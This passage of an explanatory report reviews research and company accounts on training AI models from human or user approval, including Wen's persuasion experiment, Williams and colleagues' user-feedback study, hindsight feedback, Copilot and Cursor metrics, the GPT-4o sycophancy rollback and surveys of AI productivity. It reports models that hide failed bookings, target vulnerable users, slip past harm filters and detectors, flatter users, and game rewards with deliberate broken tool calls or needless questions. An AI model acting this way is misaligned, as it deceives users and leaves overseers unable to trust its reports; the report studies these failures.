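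In a reply published with the critique, Wen's team said that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They argued that a person with a few minutes can't check a long article, so a reward model without the article was meant to imitate realistic supervision. They also said that developers without a leading laboratory's computing budget often have to shorten texts, and that nobody had instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. The evaluators' results give some support to the argument about realistic supervision. Even before training, evaluators who had the passage chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time, so three minutes with it can't have helped them much. However, the original paper didn't mention the missing passages and described its training as standard, so its readers couldn't tell how far the setup favoured persuasion.

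Training on correctness in the control run did make the answers more accurate. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could have learned to answer better than it did when trained for approval, which would weaken the criticism a little. GPT-4o also applied a strict standard. Its instructions asked whether the shortened text settled the question *unambiguously*, and a text can make one answer more likely without being unambiguous.

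Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Their corrected model still answered 28% of the questions wrongly, and nobody has measured whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than before. A model can become both more accurate and more persuasive when it is wrong, and both changes would raise approval. The original human results still describe the models that Wen's team trained, whose arguments were optimised for a judge without the passage and misled people who had it.

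The programming result has held up better, though nobody has replicated it. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. In this experiment the reward did depend partly on the program's quality, and training still raised approval without raising correctness.

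Together, the two versions of the question-answering experiment support a narrower claim than the original title suggests. Training for approval teaches a model to persuade when the judge can't tell whether the work is right, or when the model can't do the work. If the model can produce correct answers and the judge can recognise them, the same kind of training can teach it to be right. More capable models can produce more correct answers, which should help, but people also give them harder work, which is harder to check.

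### Users the model can tell apart

A model that learns from hired evaluators usually knows nothing about the person who will judge a given answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on people in general. A model that learns from its own users can do better, because the conversation contains clues about who is rating it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. (Micah Carroll is a co-author of both this paper and the critique of Wen's experiment.)

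The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it further in rounds. In each round, the current version of the model held many conversations with another language model, which played the users and reacted to its replies. The researchers labelled the most positive reactions as thumbs up and the most negative as thumbs down, then trained the model to make the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely. They stopped when user satisfaction levelled off.

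| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Supporting a harmful wish, such as a return to drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with a booking | Appearing to have made the booking | Hide that the booking had failed |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying cigarettes | Users who took the step enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | Leave out the drawbacks |
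| Questions about politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking assistant used a software tool that always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs down, so the assistant learned to avoid admitting it. It told the user that the booking had succeeded, asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The user is in the position of Lang and colleagues' partly informed judge, and the false report of a successful booking is what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering.

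All four results are adversarial in the broad sense that includes trained systems. They also follow partly from how the experiments were designed. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour and wrote simulated users who rewarded it, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They could not assume that a model with safety training would find the harmful behaviour by chance, but it did so in only a few rounds.

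In the therapy setting, it is unlikely that all users would reward bad advice, so the researchers had only a minority do so. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give such replies to those users and to behave well with everyone else. It could identify these users from background notes, which in the main experiment described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the notes left out these descriptions.

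When vulnerable users are rarer, the model has fewer examples to learn from, but harmful replies to those users are just as rewarding. If the model had treated everyone alike, encouraging a drug habit would have lost it the approval of 98 users for every two it pleased. Once it can tell them apart, it can harm the two without losing the approval of the other 98.

This barely shows up in averages. If the vulnerable 2% went from never approving to always approving, overall approval would rise by only two percentage points. If a company read 50 random conversations, there would be a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that none involved a vulnerable user. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. An assistant that remembers which explanations a programmer read in earlier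 sessions, and which he accepted at once, would have better clues than these background notes.

The harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. But language models played all the users, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged most of the harm. Real travellers eventually discover that they have no ticket, and some would complain or leave, which the short simulated conversations didn't capture. Evidence from products is needed to show whether such behaviour appears when a company trains on its actual customers.

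### Filters and detectors

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm while still training on user feedback. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data, though it made the model look safer on standard tests.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but it backfired in the booking setting. The filter removed conversations in which the assistant lied about the booking, and the model stopped lying. Instead, it more often talked the user out of the trip, which earned approval and looked harmless enough to pass the filter.

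When a filter is added, training reinforces any behaviour that pleases the user and passes the filter, including harmful behaviour that the filter misses. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. Its behaviour became more harmful than any example it had been trained on.

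Asking the model to explain itself wouldn't have been much of a check either. Williams and colleagues let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it replied, and in that reasoning it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. A grader who read the reasoning might have found the advice more acceptable.

Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output. The detector had separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. On the model trained to pass easy tests, it did little better than guessing. Detectors that work on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that training for approval has made convincing.

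### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

Another remedy is to change when people give the rating. At the end of a conversation with a shopping assistant, a customer can rate only how she expects the purchase to turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed training on *hindsight feedback*, which the rater gives after learning the outcome.

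The researchers simulated the outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. In their main test, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three products, but the customer can't. After the conversation, she buys one of them or nothing. A second language model, called the *world model*, then predicts whether the purchase meets her requirement. She rates the chatbot only after this prediction.

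Liang and colleagues scored the customer's decision independently of any rating. Buying nothing counts as 0, and buying a product without the required feature counts as −1. A suitable purchase scores

$$U = \frac{\text{price of the cheapest suitable product}}{\text{price paid}}$$

so a customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 scores 0.8.

In simulation, training on ratings given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average score on their decisions fell to −0.71, much worse than if they had ignored the chatbot and bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average score was +0.18. Immediate ratings did less damage when the chatbot learned from a fixed set of comparisons instead of generating new answers throughout training, with an average score of −0.51. This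 fits the theory, since a model that keeps trying new answers has more chances to find ones that exploit the rating.

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that products had features they lacked. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a broader change after similar training in a marketplace setting. The share of replies with a perfect rating increased by 48%, to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements) also became more common. A check for false statements would catch the invented 8K resolution but would miss most of the paltering.

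Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with hindsight. Each person rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation and again after any news about their purchase. Those who had bought something could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
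|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A customer survey at the end of the conversation would have rated the two chatbots equally good, but ratings given after the outcome differed by more than a point. This is the clearest evidence with real people that asking later can correct a circular score, though it comes from one shopping task with ten scenarios and requirements that are easy to check.

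People's first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with the quality of their decisions, though first ratings of the other chatbot were correlated with it. In the J model this correlation survives training, so the model underestimated how easily a company could notice the problem in this experiment. A company that compared a sample of ratings with the actual purchases might have noticed that the ratings no longer reflected how good people's decisions were.

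The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own underlying model to predict the outcomes, the average score was still +0.12, compared with +0.18 for a model ten times its size. The prediction doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying about the product. The world model's mistakes are unrelated to how persuasive the chatbot was. In the J model, hindsight replaces some of P with *e*, and averaging can reduce *e*.

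Hindsight helps only with outcomes the rater sees. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect a good purchase they had missed. Training on such ratings might favour a chatbot that discourages people from buying, much as the filtered booking assistant discouraged people from travelling. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

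The programmer's lookup function would be a hard case for this method. In a simulated month of ordinary customers, the search would work, and he would give the assistant five stars again. The rating would fall only if the simulation included an attacker, and a company that thought to include one could also have written a test for the attack.

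## Deployed products that measure or train on user reactions

Paying customers can undo bad work or cancel their subscriptions, unlike the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments, and this might protect a company that trains on their reactions. Most of the evidence on this comes from companies' own accounts of their products.

### Copilot's acceptance rate

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub looked for a measure in Copilot's usage logs that could indicate how productive the assistant made people. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of a free preview and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of logs. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as that they completed tasks faster with Copilot. The researchers averaged each person's answers into one productivity score.

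The acceptance rate predicted this score better than anything else in the logs, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06 with the score, and the share still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero.

Ziegler and colleagues were surprised by this but thought it made sense in hindsight, because a suggestion that a developer rewrites can still be a useful template. The correlation may also reflect enthusiasm. Both figures came from the same developers, and someone who likes Copilot may accept its suggestions more readily and report being more productive even if it saves no time. Or Copilot may suit some people's work better, so that they accept more suggestions and work faster. The survey can't separate these explanations because it had no independent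 measure of output. Ziegler and colleagues also said that perceived productivity isn't necessarily actual productivity.

They also warned against optimising the acceptance rate blindly, and described a way to raise it without helping anyone: cut each suggestion in half and offer the halves one after the other. Copilot's acceptance rate in the study was 27%, so of every 100 suggestions, developers accepted 27 and rejected 73. Suppose that everyone who accepts the first half also accepts the second, and that nobody who rejects the first half sees the second. The 27 acceptances become 54, the rejections stay at 73, and the acceptance rate is

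$$\frac{54}{54 + 73} \approx 43\%$$

The developers end up with exactly the same code.

### Accepted and retained characters

GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions*, the company explains that this focus could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and that developers had complained that it didn't reflect what they needed. GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures as well, including how many characters of suggested code developers accept and keep.

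Counting retained characters removes the gain from splitting a suggestion in two, since the halves contain as many characters as the whole. It also gives a closing bracket much less weight than a working function. But it can reward unnecessary length. If the assistant adds 200 characters of comments to a 200-character function, and the developer doesn't bother to delete them, the count doubles.

GitHub had a related problem when an early version of the model it trained with reinforcement learning produced overlong completions with too many comments. The company then penalised unnecessary commentary, but it doesn't say which part of the reward had encouraged it. Developers have little reason to remove harmless comments, even though surplus ones are easy to see, so a retention count alone might not have exposed the problem.

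Developers accepted and retained 20% more characters from the new model's suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 12% higher. The model also responded 35% faster, which benefits developers but makes the other two figures harder to interpret. A suggestion that arrives sooner is more likely to appear before the developer has typed the line, so acceptance could rise even if the code were no better.

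### Cursor Tab and the choice to suggest nothing

Cursor, the code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggested edit. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains the model directly on whether users accept its suggestions.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

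$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above that threshold. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and depends on other factors, including the size of the suggestion.

Each training step can use only data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before taking the next step. In September 2025, one round of this took an hour and a half to two hours.

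The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. In the same situations, the new model would show 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487.

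The programmer therefore gets about as many useful suggestions as before, with far fewer interruptions. That is a real improvement, and the user is the right person to judge it, since nobody else can say whether a suggestion was distracting. But the higher acceptance rate, seen alone, might suggest that the model had become much better at writing code, when most of the rise could have come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

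GitHub's figures for next edit suggestions, a similar Copilot feature, show why the two numbers need to be read together. In its account of training the feature, GitHub compares each release with the one before. The last column below is the product of the first two changes, assuming both versions had the same number of opportunities to suggest something.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions per opportunity |
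|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate and by far the largest rise in accepted suggestions. Developers told GitHub that the feature was showing too many suggestions, so GitHub made the next model offer them less readily. Developers also hid suggestions about a fifth less often after the May release and about a quarter less often after the November one, which fits the idea that they preferred fewer interruptions. However, GitHub says developers don't all share this preference, and some had asked for a more assertive feature.

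Unlike Cursor, GitHub trained this model against a grader, which was a large reasoning model given written criteria for a good edit. GitHub used acceptance to decide which models to release, and tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer before one did well enough in November. The November figures may be slightly too high because the best of many candidates has usually scored well partly by chance, an effect called regressional Goodhart.

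Neither Cursor's reward nor the acceptance rate measures what happens to the code afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users accept a short, insecure lookup function 70% of the time and a longer, secure version 50% of the time. Under the illustrative reward, the short function would average 0.45 and the secure one 0.25. Training would favour the insecure function, even without flattery or persuasive explanations, because users prefer short code they can read at a glance.

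### Composer's live training

In March 2026, Cursor described a more ambitious version of the same approach for Composer, its model for coding agents. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company turns users' reactions to the current version into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for any serious loss of ability. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

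Their main argument for training on real users is that a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. A model trained on simulated users may learn to satisfy preferences that real users don't have. Training on real users removes that error, which was a main weakness of the laboratory experiments on user feedback.

In a randomised comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The first two changes are small, and people who wait less may also complain less, so the figures are weak evidence that the edits themselves got better.

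The model also found two ways to get better rewards without doing better work. One was to make broken tool calls deliberately. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, such as with a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a negative reward. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. A task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken call scores better. Cursor Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but there the company wanted the model to hold back when it was likely to be wrong. Cursor fixed the problem in Composer by counting broken calls as failures.

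The second trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Composer learned to do this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. A good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

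This trick could even have improved the persistence figure. For example, if 90% of edits persist on 80 easy requests and 40% persist on 20 hard ones, then 72 + 8 = 80 of Composer's 100 edits persist when it attempts them all. If it asks questions on the hard ones instead, 72 of its 80 edits persist, or 90%. The rate rises by ten points, but users lose eight edits they would have kept. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the model in their comparison still behaved this way.

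### Which faults users can see

Cursor accepts that live training gives a model more chances to exploit its reward, because every part of the product that collects or processes feedback could contain a flaw. But it argues that exploits are harder to get away with than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and won't be satisfied with a trick, while a benchmark gives a cheating model a higher score. Jackson and colleagues conclude that each attempted exploit works like a bug report, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

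The last step is true only because of its condition. A reward based on whether edits persist and whether people complain captures what users notice, but users may also want things they can't check, such as the secure lookup function the programmer certainly wanted.

Composer's tricks don't support the argument very well either. A user can see that an agent has failed at a task or asked a pointless question, but that helps only if the user's reaction affects the reward. The company was discarding the examples that would have recorded the failed tasks, and it credits its own monitoring, not complaints, with catching the pointless questions.

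Timing matters too. Most interactions with Composer were short enough for Cursor to get feedback within an hour of an edit. The table lists some likely cases.

| Fault in the edit | When the developer might notice | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The program won't start | Within minutes | The developer undoes the edit or complains, and the reward falls |
| The wrong function changed as well | While reading the edit, or days later | Depends on how carefully the developer reads |
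| A report that runs once a month now has wrong totals | Weeks later | None, because the feedback has already gone into training |
| An attacker can read the customer database | After an attack, or never | None, or positive if the edit looks tidy |

Live training should therefore reduce faults like the first one. It might not reduce the last, insecure code, and might make it more common if such code is easier to produce or quicker to approve. Developers who undo broken edits act like the filter in Williams and colleagues' experiments, and they let through code that works on the examples they try.

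Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to improve as agents take on longer jobs, because the user will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Some things are easier to judge from a complete result, such as whether the new feature works. But a complete result also contains more code, and a developer who comes back after a few hours to a change in forty files will probably read less of it. Whether feedback improves overall will depend on how much of the result the developer can test by using it.

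Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, each trained on that organisation's reactions. Such a model could learn a team's naming conventions and preferred libraries, which the team is well placed to judge. But it could also learn to neglect what the team overlooks. For example, if a team's reviewers never open the test files, its model gets no reward for writing good tests.

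### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a larger and more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

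OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse.

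A small calculation shows how a mixture can tip over. Suppose the main signal takes away 1 point for a flattering answer and the user ratings add 2. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, flattery changes the total reward by

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 2 = -0.7$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training starts to favour flattery. User ratings can cause this without being the largest part of the reward. These numbers are invented. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that trains the same model with and without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

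Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Expert testers inside the company, who talk to each model before its release, did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

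The user trial was a poor check on this change because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the company had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. The J model predicts that raters will confirm that training worked if they respond to the same persuasion that influenced the training signal. A positive trial was therefore evidence that people liked the model, but it provided almost no evidence that the model's advice was good.

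The expert testers had an advantage because they judged the model against OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, which discourages sycophancy, and not just by whether they enjoyed the conversation. However, the newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common in AI development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that relying on a sense that a model is odd feels risky. OpenAI has publicly described one occasion when its testers were uneasy and right. We would also need to know how often they felt uneasy about models that turned out fine to decide how much weight their unease deserves.

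The episode partly supports Cursor's argument. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it monitored that weekend, and it withdrew the update within days. Users in the trial had approved of the flattery, but the fault was visible once enough people were using the model and the company was looking for problems. A milder fault, such as occasionally leaving out an unwelcome fact, would have been much harder to spot.

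OpenAI promised to measure sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if user trials went well. Both changes add evidence that doesn't come from users' approval. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early, which might produce more detailed comments but would still rely on the judgement of people influenced by the model. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help where people find out how the advice turned out, as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment did. It helps less where the model has gradually changed what satisfies people.

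### Ratings of conversations that may mislead people

While OpenAI's account concerns one update, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a general pattern in how users rate conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They call a conversation *disempowering* if it gives the user false beliefs, or leads them to make value judgements or take actions that don't fit their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows a user's true values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Examples include an AI confirming a user's theory that the government is following them, judging whether their partner is a bad person, or writing every message they send to a romantic interest.

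Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read private chats. On a set that people had also labelled, over 95% of its classifications were within one level of the human label. The scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so agreement within one level is a fairly lenient test.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

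The low figure for software is not evidence that programmers judge Claude's code accurately, because the classification concerned beliefs and decisions that involve a person's values. A first screening step removed conversations with little bearing on these, such as purely technical ones, so a programmer who accepted an insecure function would normally not have been counted.

To study approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of positive ratings in each group with the share across the whole sample.

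| What was at stake | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| The user's moral judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| The user's personal decisions and actions | Above average | Well below average |

People tended to approve of conversations in which the AI validated their beliefs or made decisions for them. The pattern held in every subject area, so it can't be explained only by people who ask about relationships giving more generous ratings than people who ask about code. People who had acted on the AI's words and regretted it were much less pleased. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then said it didn't really represent them. People who had come to believe something false were still happy with the conversation.

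The data don't quite show that ratings correct themselves after people act on bad advice, or that they fail to when the advice has changed what people believe. Each conversation had one rating, so nobody compared the same person's opinion before and after acting. The signs the researchers used to identify harmful actions and false beliefs also reflect how satisfied users were. They often recognised harmful actions by expressions of regret, and people who express regret will give low ratings. They recognised false beliefs partly by statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. If someone sent a disastrous message and never returned to the chat, the conversation would contain no sign that they had acted.

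The above-average ratings for *potential* don't have this problem, because the classification depended on what the AI and the user did, not on whether the user liked the outcome. Their problem is that someone who asks for a finished message and gets a good one has received what they wanted, and may never regret it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also had no alternative replies to compare, so they can't say how the same users would have rated an assistant that asked for the user's own view.

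The researchers then tested whether a reward model of the kind used in training favours disempowering answers, as the users did. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best from larger and larger groups of these. If it favoured disempowering answers, they should have become more common among its picks as the groups grew, but their frequency changed little.

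This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a company can build a reward with less of the bias in raw thumbs-up data, at least on these prompts. But the preference model didn't discourage such answers either, and the model that classified them was noisy and sometimes classified answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them. In the GPT-4o update, the main reward signal didn't itself reward flattery, but it wasn't enough to prevent flattery once other changes had weakened it.

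### What the companies haven't published

GitHub and Cursor both test their models' code before releasing the models, using measures that don't depend on users' approval. GitHub runs completions to see whether programs build and pass their tests, and Cursor checks each new version of Composer for regressions on its own benchmarks. But the improvements they announced are in acceptance, retention, complaints and speed. GitHub also reported that its model beat a small general-purpose OpenAI model on a public coding benchmark, but this doesn't show whether the new model writes more correct code than the Copilot model it replaced.

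Cursor has not published the number of faults per accepted suggestion for the old and new Tab models. The 28% rise in acceptance rate would suggest that users' reactions are a good training signal for code if that number fell, but much less so if it rose. Nothing Cursor has published rules out either result.

The known failures are also a biased sample, because companies can report only the failures they notice. An attentive person can spot Copilot's surplus comments, Composer's needless questions and GPT-4o's flattery by reading the output or looking at a chart of the model's behaviour. This doesn't show that many other failures are hidden, but it does mean the reports can't be used to estimate how often training on user reactions goes wrong.

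Changes in user ratings can be hard to interpret, even with a long record. In Anthropic's sample of rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, most sharply around June. The assistant may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that as models improve, fewer people press thumbs down over simple failures, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback. A company that trains on ratings would then be learning from a different mix of users and problems each year without intending to.

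Outside researchers can rarely check any of this. Anthropic has acknowledged that the analyses AI companies publish often address questions the companies chose themselves, and it ran a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. To judge the quality of programmers' work, outside researchers would need the code those programmers deployed as well as their conversations and ratings.

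## Workplace surveys and output records

Most employers can ask staff how much AI helps them and count what they produce, but few can run a randomised trial or audit all the code their staff write.

### Speed, output and value

A survey can ask how much faster people work with AI, how much more they produce, or how much more valuable their work is. These questions can have very different answers. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the other nine tenths, the same week's work would have taken

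$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9 \text{ weeks}$$

without it. That person can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But they might never have built the website without AI, and if it isn't worth much, AI has added little value.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed a threefold gain in speed from AI, but the median claims about value were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked about value in three ways: how many months it would have taken to produce last month's value without AI, how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need to hire, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. An answer of "two months" to the first question should correspond to "half" on the third, but the gains implied by the two sets of answers differed noticeably.

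All these questions ask people to imagine working without AI, so the answers can contain the same errors as the developers' estimates in METR's first trial, even if nobody has trained the AI to raise people's ratings. Platformer cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92% of daily AI users reported being more productive, but a large sample doesn't remove an error that all the respondents share.

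METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the others seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that these employees knew about its earlier findings and gave more realistic answers, but they may also have overcorrected or done different kinds of work. If the first explanation is right, reading about a trial can change someone's survey answer without changing their work.

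Using records instead of people's memories still leaves the problem of which tasks to count. In an exploratory analysis of transcripts, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code. The analysis covered only tasks that people had chosen to do with the agent, and METR (2026) describes the result as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

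### Surveys inside AI companies

Anthropic has reported staff surveys in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. A March 2026 poll covered 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

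That last condition should exclude the unnecessary website, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count such tasks anyway. The essay gives only the median answer of four, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone said four or the answers ranged from one to twenty. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

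Anthropic still finds the claim plausible, noting that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The two numbers support each other less than they seem to, because an engineer who sees eight times as much code under her name will probably feel more productive whether or not the code is useful. Anthropic also notes that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than before, and treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. That may be right, but staff will also correct Claude less as they come to trust it.

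One of the company's examples has better evidence. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors by a factor of one thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a human four years, but it wouldn't have been done otherwise, so the estimate doesn't measure time saved. The drop in errors is a much better measure of what the company gained.

The essay used the poll to support its argument that AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's August Risk Report was more cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it concluded that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Both results can be true, because a person's output can quadruple while the research as a whole is held up by a lack of computing power or by pending decisions. But the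 report's conclusion does mean that the company didn't treat its employees' median answer as a measure of its own pace.

### A company that set a target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was merged *pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project's code, and merging it adds them to the code.

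He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests written per active developer per month rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI accounts for only part of this rise. The study's main estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company in the same month, is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and other methods gave smaller effects.

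The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues conclude that developers were probably not gaming the metric, but note that none of their checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes.

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, stayed about the same. He and colleagues also call the share that merged essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Neither figure is strong evidence of quality, because the company had also changed how it reviewed code. Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the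 end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

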